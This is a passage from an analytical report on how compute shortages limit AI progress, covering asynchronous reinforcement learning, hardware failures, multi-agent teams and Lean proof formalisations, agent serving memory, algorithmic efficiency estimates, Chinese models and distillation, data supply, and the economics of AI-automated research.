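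The tasks often run on ordinary processors (CPUs). A model that learns programming needs an environment in which to run and test its code, and each attempt needs a separate copy. If 100,000 attempts run at once and each uses two processor cores, the developer needs 200,000 cores. When tests are slow, the accelerators have to wait or switch to other attempts, and the paused attempts still take up memory. A shortage of CPUs can therefore leave the much more expensive accelerators idle.

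Asynchronous training removes the wait between rounds. Some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the model with whatever has finished. The drawback is stale data, since an older version of the model produced the attempts and the current one might act differently. Systems usually limit how old an attempt can be:

**current version − version that produced the attempt ≤ limit**

They also adjust the weight of each attempt according to how likely the current model is to produce it. If the current model differs greatly from the older version, these corrections become unreliable.

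A strict age limit causes a different problem by discarding long attempts. If the model updates every ten minutes, an attempt that takes an hour is six versions old when it finishes, so a limit of four versions excludes every attempt of that length. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that such filtering can bias training towards shorter, easier examples. This matters for general capability because long tasks are the ones developers most want models to learn.

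The paper's solution distinguishes the time an attempt spends in progress from the time it spends waiting to be used. It counts waiting time in full, but counts time in progress according to how much the model's behaviour on the attempt has changed since it began. In the paper's experiments, the method reached its best score in 2 hours 54 minutes, sooner than either synchronous or ordinary asynchronous training. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps stale attempts but limits the bias they introduce, and proves that training still converges under random delays. Its main test with delays tied to answer length used a simulated system, so the evidence for very large runs is weaker than the evidence for recovery from failures.

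### What the losses cost

Failures waste a smaller share of a developer's total capacity than of its largest run. Final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so if failures wasted 20% of the time in those runs, the loss would be about 1.4% of the total. Most other jobs use far fewer chips. *TrainMover* cites figures showing that Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures. If each restart took ten minutes, those jobs would lose about 2% of their time. When a chip that serves users fails, the other copies of the model keep working. Altogether, failures probably waste a few per cent of a large developer's capacity.

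If training compute rises 4.5-fold a year, a 20% loss in the record run is equivalent to less than two months of growth. If only 44% of the run's time were productive, as Meta calculated for whole-job restarts, the loss would be equivalent to between six and seven months.

Reinforcement learning could waste several times as much computing capacity as hardware failures do. If it used a fifth of a developer's chips and left them idle half the time, it would waste 10% of the developer's total capacity.

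## Can running more agents make up for less training?

When chips, power or breakdowns limit training, a developer can still use more inference compute on each task. This can replace a good deal of training if the task divides into separate parts and answers can be checked easily and reliably, but much less if each step depends on the one before or answers are hard to check.

### Three ways to spend more on a task

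The simplest way is to let a model reason for longer. A model that writes out intermediate steps can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Language models made their first gains on ARC-AGI-2 this way. But the model writes its reasoning one token at a time, so adding chips does little to shorten the wait. At 60 tokens a second, a million tokens of reasoning take 4.6 hours.

A developer can also run many attempts and keep one that passes a check, or split the task among several agents. Both methods can use many chips at once.

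The choice between more inference and more training depends partly on how many tasks the model will do. Suppose training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model uses a trillion parameters per token and generates 10,000 tokens per attempt. Each attempt takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP, so making 100 attempts per task instead of one adds about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per task. A training run ten times larger would add 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. If both options improved the results equally, extra attempts would need less compute for up to about 1.4 billion tasks. The break-even point is probably several times lower, because chips usually run further below their peak in inference than in training.

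Extra attempts therefore suit rare, valuable problems better than everyday questions. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to inference, so answering every request ten times would have multiplied its total compute bill by about 5.5.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, *k* attempts include at least one success with probability

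**1 − (1 − *p*)^*k***

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

When the chance *p* that a single attempt succeeds is small, the number of attempts needed is roughly proportional to 1/*p*. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 230 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and training that doubled its success rate would roughly halve that number. If the success rate is still zero after training, more attempts won't help.

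The formula gives the chance that a right answer exists somewhere in the pile, and someone still has to find it. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a share *f* of wrong ones. If the system keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

***p* ÷ (*p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))**

If a model gets 1% of attempts right and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer has only about a 50% chance of being correct, however long the system keeps trying. If the checker accepts only one wrong answer in 10,000, that chance rises to 99%. A weak model therefore needs a much stricter checker than a strong model does. Without a checker, a system can choose the most common answer, but this fails when the attempts tend to contain the same mistake.

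Attempts by the same model are also rarely independent. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 10% across many tasks. If the rate is 10% on every task, ten attempts at each will solve 65% of them. If it is 20% on half the tasks and zero on the rest, ten attempts will solve 45%, and further attempts can never raise the total above 50%. If the model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, repeated attempts won't solve any more.

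### One agent or a team?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts, the tools and the maximum number of working steps the same, so a team had to share out roughly the budget that a single agent had to itself. The teams had up to four agents and used four designs:

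- In an independent team, agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the others can also exchange messages directly.

The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change when a team did the work.

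| Tasks | Single agent | Highest reported team result | Lowest reported team result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
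| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Teams made almost no difference on average across all the tasks and designs (−0.3%). They did best in finance because the work divides naturally into separate parts. One agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The lead agent then combined their findings.

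In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the item. A single agent did this in three short steps. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up budget that a single agent would have spent on the task.

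Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks that a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the time, though decentralised teams still gained a little on office work. Better training can therefore remove the benefit of using a team on a given task. The 45% threshold is rough because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results. The software and command-line tests had just 20 tasks each, so the small differences there may be due to chance.

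These results show that dividing work among agents under a fixed budget often wastes compute, but a developer with spare chips could give each agent a full budget. The runs with independent teams were also not a test of repeated attempts, because nothing selected the right answer from the outputs.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a later experiment that increased the number of agents. Each agent used the fewest tokens to build an application when the team had about eight agents. In larger teams each agent used more, so total token use grew faster than the team. A larger team might still be worth the extra tokens if it finished sooner or did better work.

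Even with free communication, the order of the steps limits how much time a team can save:

**greatest speed-up = total work ÷ longest chain of dependent work**

A project at Tsinghua University fell far short of this limit. *AI写下近百万行代码* (韩, 2026), a report in *China Science Daily*, describes a system that translated four theorems about finite groups into a form that a computer can check. The work contained 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain of dependencies between them was 458 levels deep. If each statement took equally long, even an unlimited number of agents could work at most 66 times faster than one. In practice, running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times faster, partly because the system made changes one at a time if they could affect the whole project.

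### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. The agents worked from a simplified version of the first proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years, but the agents finished it in 11 days, producing 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems.

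The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress but then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. The paper comes from DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory that developed the software that solved the problem. That software, also called Prove2Me, keeps a shared graph of theorems and their dependencies, which the agents used to choose what to prove next. It stores each statement separately from its proof, so one agent can build on a theorem while another is still proving it. It also describes each theorem in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse one another's results.

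Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the run. Before work began on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's planned proof, and the second agent dropped the plan. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three more weeks to finish proving a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished that evening.

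People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics, though they sometimes set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. They followed a published exposition of the proof, built on Lean's community library and adapted 106 files from two existing projects. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

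The agents wrote about six billion tokens using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. A developer guide from Noqta lists the price of the earlier Fable 5 as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the output would cost $300,000, or about $10 for each theorem in the proof. The full cost would be higher because it would also include the tokens the agents read.

The agents used very little compute compared with training. Even if the model uses a trillion parameters per token, writing six billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1/80,000 of the estimate for training GPT-6 Astra. If reading took a hundred times as much compute as writing, the total would still be only about 0.1% of that training run. The agents could achieve so much with this little compute because Anthropic had already trained a model that could prove most of the individual steps.

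Smaller projects have cost far less. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into processor instructions. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system. Anthropic's researchers also used three personal subscriptions to formalise another theorem about prime numbers in three days.

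### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote more than 500 articles, totalling roughly 15,000 pages, to prove that their list of these groups was complete. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the start-up used dozens of agents to produce a Lean version of the whole proof, 43.1 million lines long, in 24 days.

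People did more here than in the Fermat project. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents and gave them an initial blueprint. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, the blueprint divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors.

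The published proof also needed repairs. Most of the errors were minor, but Axiom singled out 34 more serious departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Huxiu reports that a key claim in a 1986 argument was false. The repair required a new theorem, developed with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. The agents therefore did more than copy a finished argument, but they had specialist help with the hardest part.

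Nine days after announcing this work, the company released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a computer-checked version of a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry. The method evidently works on other large bodies of mathematics.

### Why proofs suit teams of agents

Lean rejects nearly every wrong proof, so *f* in the formula above is close to zero. Agents can make thousands of failed attempts without letting an error into the finished work. A proof can also be split into parts that agents work on separately, because an agent needs only a theorem's statement to use it. In both projects, the agents also had a published argument that gave them most of the plan.

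One weakness of this check is that Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a statement, not that the statement is the one people meant. The Fermat agents therefore reviewed one another's statements, and Anthropic confirmed that the final theorem matched the version in Lean's community library.

The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Anthropic's proof also passed two independent external checkers, so it doesn't depend on one program. But a system that makes millions of attempts is likely to find any flaw in its checker eventually, so it needs a stricter check than a few human submissions would.

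Most valuable work has no check this reliable. Tests catch many programming errors but miss others, and a business plan may take years to prove right or wrong. In such fields, a developer can still run more attempts, but choosing among them takes judgement, which depends on training.

### How many agents can the chips serve?

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world could soon have nearly 2 billion AI agents. This estimate is an upper bound and assumes the agents run on cheap models. Stronger models need more hardware per agent, and much of it stores what each agent has already read.

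*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) recorded 393 coding sessions at SemiAnalysis and replayed them on different chips. In tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of input and produced 413 tokens of output. An agent typically reads a long history, writes a short command, and then reads the history again with the result added.

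Chips keep the history in the key-value cache because reprocessing it every time would waste a lot of computation. In these sessions, more than 95% of the input could come from the cache. At 95%, a chip has to process only about 4,400 new input tokens for the median request, which cuts the total tokens it processes about 18-fold. However, each agent's cache has to stay in memory while the agent waits for its tools.

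Memory limits how many agents a server can handle. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips could cache about 43 million tokens. With 384 sessions running, or 48 per chip, 91% of the input was already in high-bandwidth memory. A server with eight older B200 chips could cache only 22 million tokens, and with 196 sessions running, the share fell to 73%.

The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but about twice the room for agents, because the model takes up the same space on both. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro fills about 800 gigabytes, which leaves about 740 gigabytes on the B200 server and 1,500 on the B300 server. Dividing that memory by the number of cached tokens gives about 34 kilobytes per token, so an agent with a history of 88,000 tokens takes up about 3 gigabytes.

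Operators can move idle caches to ordinary memory. On the B200 server, caches stored there supplied nearly another 20% of the input. This works best when ordinary memory is 1.5 to 3 times as large as the cache in high-bandwidth memory, because it usually holds a copy of that entire cache. Agents therefore add to demand for both kinds of memory while both are scarce.

Stored context is useful only if the next request reaches the chips that hold it. In one test of another model, MiniMax M3, each of four chips had a private share of the cache, and requests often went to the wrong chip. The cache held only 28.8% of the input where it was needed, when 96% was possible, so the chips reprocessed about 18 times as much input as necessary. Teams of agents make reuse harder because each new subagent starts with a fresh context that the chips have to process from the beginning.

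Links between chips matter too, because the largest models don't fit on one server. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is too big for a server with eight B200s. Operators also often use some chips to process input and others to generate output, and must send the cache from one group to the other.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measured how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt at a fixed speed, and found that racks of closely connected chips served more than single servers. Quilici and colleagues found an exception: with MiniMax M3, single servers did more work per dollar. On the racks, the software that directs requests could become the bottleneck, so better hardware may help little until that software improves.

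FLOP/s leaves out most of these limits. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li introduces in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li combined the index with chip sales data to get the November 2026 figures of 4.6-fold annual growth for agent workloads and 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. Agent capacity per unit of arithmetic capacity therefore rose about 77% a year, so a forecast based on FLOP/s alone would have badly underestimated how many more agents the world's chips could run.

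At 4.6-fold growth a year, capacity doubles about every five and a half months, but making a hundred attempts at every task instead of one would use up three years of that growth. Demand is also rising for other reasons, and Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Developers short of training compute will therefore probably be short of inference compute too, and will have to reserve large teams of agents for the tasks where they help most.

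## Can better algorithms replace hardware, and could data run out first?

A developer short of chips can also look for methods that need fewer of them. By most estimates, better methods have every year at least doubled what a given amount of training compute achieves, so models would keep improving for a while even if developers stopped adding hardware. But much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs, and a good part comes from better data, which may run short.

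### What a threefold gain is worth

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute an old and a new method need to reach the same performance. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year while training compute grows 4.5-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and rises a thousandfold in 2.7 years. The same rise would take 6.3 years from better methods alone, or 4.6 years from more compute alone.

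The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, or 22,000-fold over the period.

Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since become more doubtful about its method. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he concedes that the study treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given date. Correcting for this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. But the study also left out post-training (the reinforcement learning and other work that follows pretraining), which has produced many recent gains.

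Newer estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and looks at the models with the best methods. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, tracks the model that needs the least training compute to match a level others have already reached. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and focuses mainly on the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

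| Source | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the best methods | 9× (3–40×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60×, depending on how the levels are averaged |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates pooled | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) |

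Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. "Several times a year" is about as precise as the evidence allows. The high figures are also based on benchmarks, and developers can train a model for a benchmark without making it equally good at other work.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Most changes altered efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together, the improvements they tested made the model only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced after 2017. Adding published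 estimates for untested improvements still left the total gain below 100-fold.

Then they trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was 7.9-fold at one level of prediction error and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for notable models in 2023, they get

**352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360**

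This equals 2.1× per year. The first two factors depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

Ho and colleagues had considered this possibility and left it out of their main model because their data suggested the effect was negligible. The new experiments are more direct evidence, but their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The evidence is much stronger for an advantage that grows with scale than for the figure of 352.

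The result also means that "progress per year" depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts one good design and then only trains it with more compute each year, without discovering anything new. Its efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

A developer whose compute is stuck would then miss many of the gains that larger rivals get from the same published ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

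**capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T***

If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, while tripling *T* raises it ninefold. Good methods are also harder for the developer to find, because a method that works better at large scale may show no advantage in a small experiment.

However, the same work offers a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because growing compute made such methods useful. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at a fixed scale. We can't tell from past data how many they would find, because compute has grown throughout.

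Evidence from released models also suggests that developers with the most compute have an advantage, at least at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and attributed 80–90% of the performance of the best ones to training compute. That share is probably too high, because they overstate how fast frontier compute grew. The best early model in their comparison is Meta's Llama 2 70B, but GPT-4 was already out and had used about 30 times as much compute.

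The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score on a broad knowledge test fell 50-fold in about two years. A developer short of chips can therefore reproduce older abilities with relatively little compute, but will find it much harder to take the lead.

### How much compute does a new idea need?

Finding better methods takes experiments, so a chip shortage could slow algorithmic progress too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute of every model trained for the original paper and, where the paper gave enough detail, recorded the combined speed of the chips.

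The innovations took surprisingly little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer ran on eight Nvidia chips from 2016 and took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a twenty-millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. Some of these still need many chips for a short test.

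Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. About half needed no more than the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half could have been developed on eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. They also exclude post-training and anything closed developers kept secret. OpenAI spent about two-thirds of its 2024 compute budget on research other than final training runs, which suggests that finding and testing methods takes far more compute than the published successes alone. However, researchers under a compute cap would waste less and look for ideas that need less compute.

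Counting innovations also gives each one equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two of them, the transformer and a better balance of model size and data, produced most of the gain. The transformer would have fit easily under either cap, but the work that established the better balance would have exceeded both, because it included training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, hundreds of times GPT-2's total.

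The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations has also been rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount. If that trend continues, a typical one would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A developer limited to a few thousand chips by a shortage could still work on many ideas. The shortage would do more to stop it from testing them at scale, or from benefiting from the ones that need scale.

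### Faster matrix multiplication

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices therefore takes roughly *n*^2.25 operations, compared with *n*^3 for the ordinary method. Decades of earlier work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved that part again. The November paper adds the proof that no method can have a lower exponent, and includes a formal version of the exponent in Lean. Since training consists largely of matrix multiplication, the faster method sounds like a way around the chip shortage.

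The exponent describes how the work grows with size but leaves out a constant factor, which can be enormous. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, *n*^3 is about 860 times *n*^2.25, so the new method would be slower at this size if its constant were more than 860 times the ordinary method's.

Data movement also limits how much a faster algorithm can help. On a GB200, the arithmetic for multiplying two such matrices takes about nine times as long as moving their data, so even if the arithmetic took no time, the multiplication would be only about nine times faster. Faster methods also tend to move more data and accumulate larger rounding errors, which is a problem when chips already use 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Volker Strassen published the first faster method in 1969, but AI developers still mostly use the ordinary one because accelerators have circuits built for it.

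### China as a test

Chinese developers offer a natural test of how far efficiency can make up for a shortage of hardware. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the United States took 78% of the AI compute added worldwide in the first half of the year. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of its AI computing performance, because export controls leave it dependent on weaker chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) reports that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

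Their models are much closer than that. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities, with a range of four to 14 months. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI data published in May.

A lag of several months sounds small for a tenfold shortage of compute, but the frontier moves quickly. If both sides have equally good methods, then

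**lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)**

With effective compute growing 13.5-fold a year, a tenfold compute gap produces a lag of about 11 months. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the lag is about seven months, which matches the observed average. Chinese developers may therefore not need to be unusually efficient to stay as close as they have. But if growth in frontier training compute has slowed as much as the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra suggests, and methods improve threefold a year, the lag should be about 17 months, so something else must be helping Chinese developers stay close.

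Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most likely candidate. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5% for R1, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8%.

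Ho tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It depends on someone else having trained the stronger model, so it helps a developer catch up rather than lead. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

Rented chips could explain some of the rest. Epoch AI's national figures rely mainly on customs records, so they probably miss chips that a Chinese company rents in another country. Ho names cloud rental and smuggling as ways around the controls, but does not say how much compute they supply. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from tighter rules, has asked American policymakers to further restrict those developers' access to compute and distillation.

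Some of the apparent closeness comes from the choice of tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten leading American models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. But according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, far behind the leaders.

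UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found Kimi K3 significantly below the best recent models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the uneven results. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that the model is at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

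Gaps in percentage points are harder to interpret. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned *China Daily*, puts the performance gap at around 3%. On a test that the best models have nearly solved, a 3% gap can represent many months of progress or almost none.

The comparison is good evidence that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can stay within about a year of them while it can learn from them. In a shortage that affected everyone, nobody would have a stronger model to copy, so the comparison is poor evidence about that case.

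### How much of the progress is data?

Most estimates count better data as algorithmic progress, since it also lowers the compute needed for a given score. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to measure the gains from better data and better model designs separately. They trained models on different combinations of published designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient.

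The first collection held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later ones draw on the whole web, and their makers train programs to select the text that most improves a model.

Large models may gain less from this selection, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Better designs also keep very large training runs stable and affordable, a benefit the experiment couldn't capture.

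Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, adds that developers now choose data for the skills that benchmarks measure. Qwen3, a model from 2025, was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Llama 2, from 2023, was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and probably knows more about obscure forum posts. Losing that knowledge matters little, but it means that some of the measured gain comes from focusing training on a narrower set of skills.

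### Will human text run out?

Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), allowing for quality and some repetition. If Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 300 trillion in less than three years.

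How soon a single run needs that much text depends on the number of tokens per active parameter. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token,

**compute = 6 × tokens² ÷ tokens per parameter**

| Tokens per parameter | Compute at which a run uses 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 500 | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make models cheaper to run. Dwarkesh Patel and Han say that frontier models use up to 100 times that ratio, as shown in the last row of the table. Beam used about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. At such ratios, a pretraining run with the compute of GPT-6 Astra would need more human text than the central estimate of the stock. GPT-6 Astra itself may have needed less, because part of its compute probably went to reinforcement learning.

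A developer that runs short of data can train a larger model on fewer tokens. The larger model costs more to serve but not necessarily more to train. The developer can also repeat data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text, but the benefit of further repetition faded. Dozens of passes over a small, carefully chosen collection work worse than fewer passes over a larger, less carefully chosen one.

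Synthetic data can add more, but generating it takes compute. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a model trains on everything that another model of the same size generates, the total compute is a third higher than for training alone. If a checker accepts only one attempt in ten, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, and the total compute more than quadruples. Chips also run further below their peak speed when generating text than when training, so the increase in chip time is even larger.

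Training environments for reinforcement learning also make a model much less dependent on the supply of human text, because it learns from its own checked attempts. The developer needs enough varied tasks, reliable checkers and the compute to generate attempts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including such environments. For comparison, OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025.

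Evidence from 2026 does not show data limiting progress before compute. Early that year, Ho noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was probably the reason. That would be surprising if data were generally scarce. Dwarkesh Patel and Han warn that pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data added little, but they did not test whether it does and have no particular reason to think so.

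A data shortage is more likely for tasks that no program can check. Developers have to pay experts to write examples or grade attempts for these tasks, and more chips can do little to speed up that work.

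## If AI does the research, do chips still limit progress?

AI agents already do part of the research at leading developers. If they could do all of it, a developer would have the equivalent of a vast research staff, but no more chips until it built or rented some. Progress might then speed up sharply because more researchers find more improvements, or it might stall because the chips can run only some of the tests those researchers need. Which happens depends largely on how well labour can replace experimental compute, the computing a developer uses for research runs other than a model's final training.

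### How far can labour replace experiments?

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

**research output = (*a* × compute^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × labour^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/elasticity**

Here *a* is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity measures how readily one input can replace the other. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which a developer that minimises its costs will increase its compute per researcher. When the elasticity is zero, the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like taxis and drivers. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either caps output. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

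With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes

**research output = 2 ÷ (1/compute + 1/labour)**

One unit of each input gives one unit of output. If compute stays fixed and labour grows tenfold, output rises to 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8. However much labour the developer adds, the compute term stays at 1, so output can at most double. The table gives the same calculation for other elasticities, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

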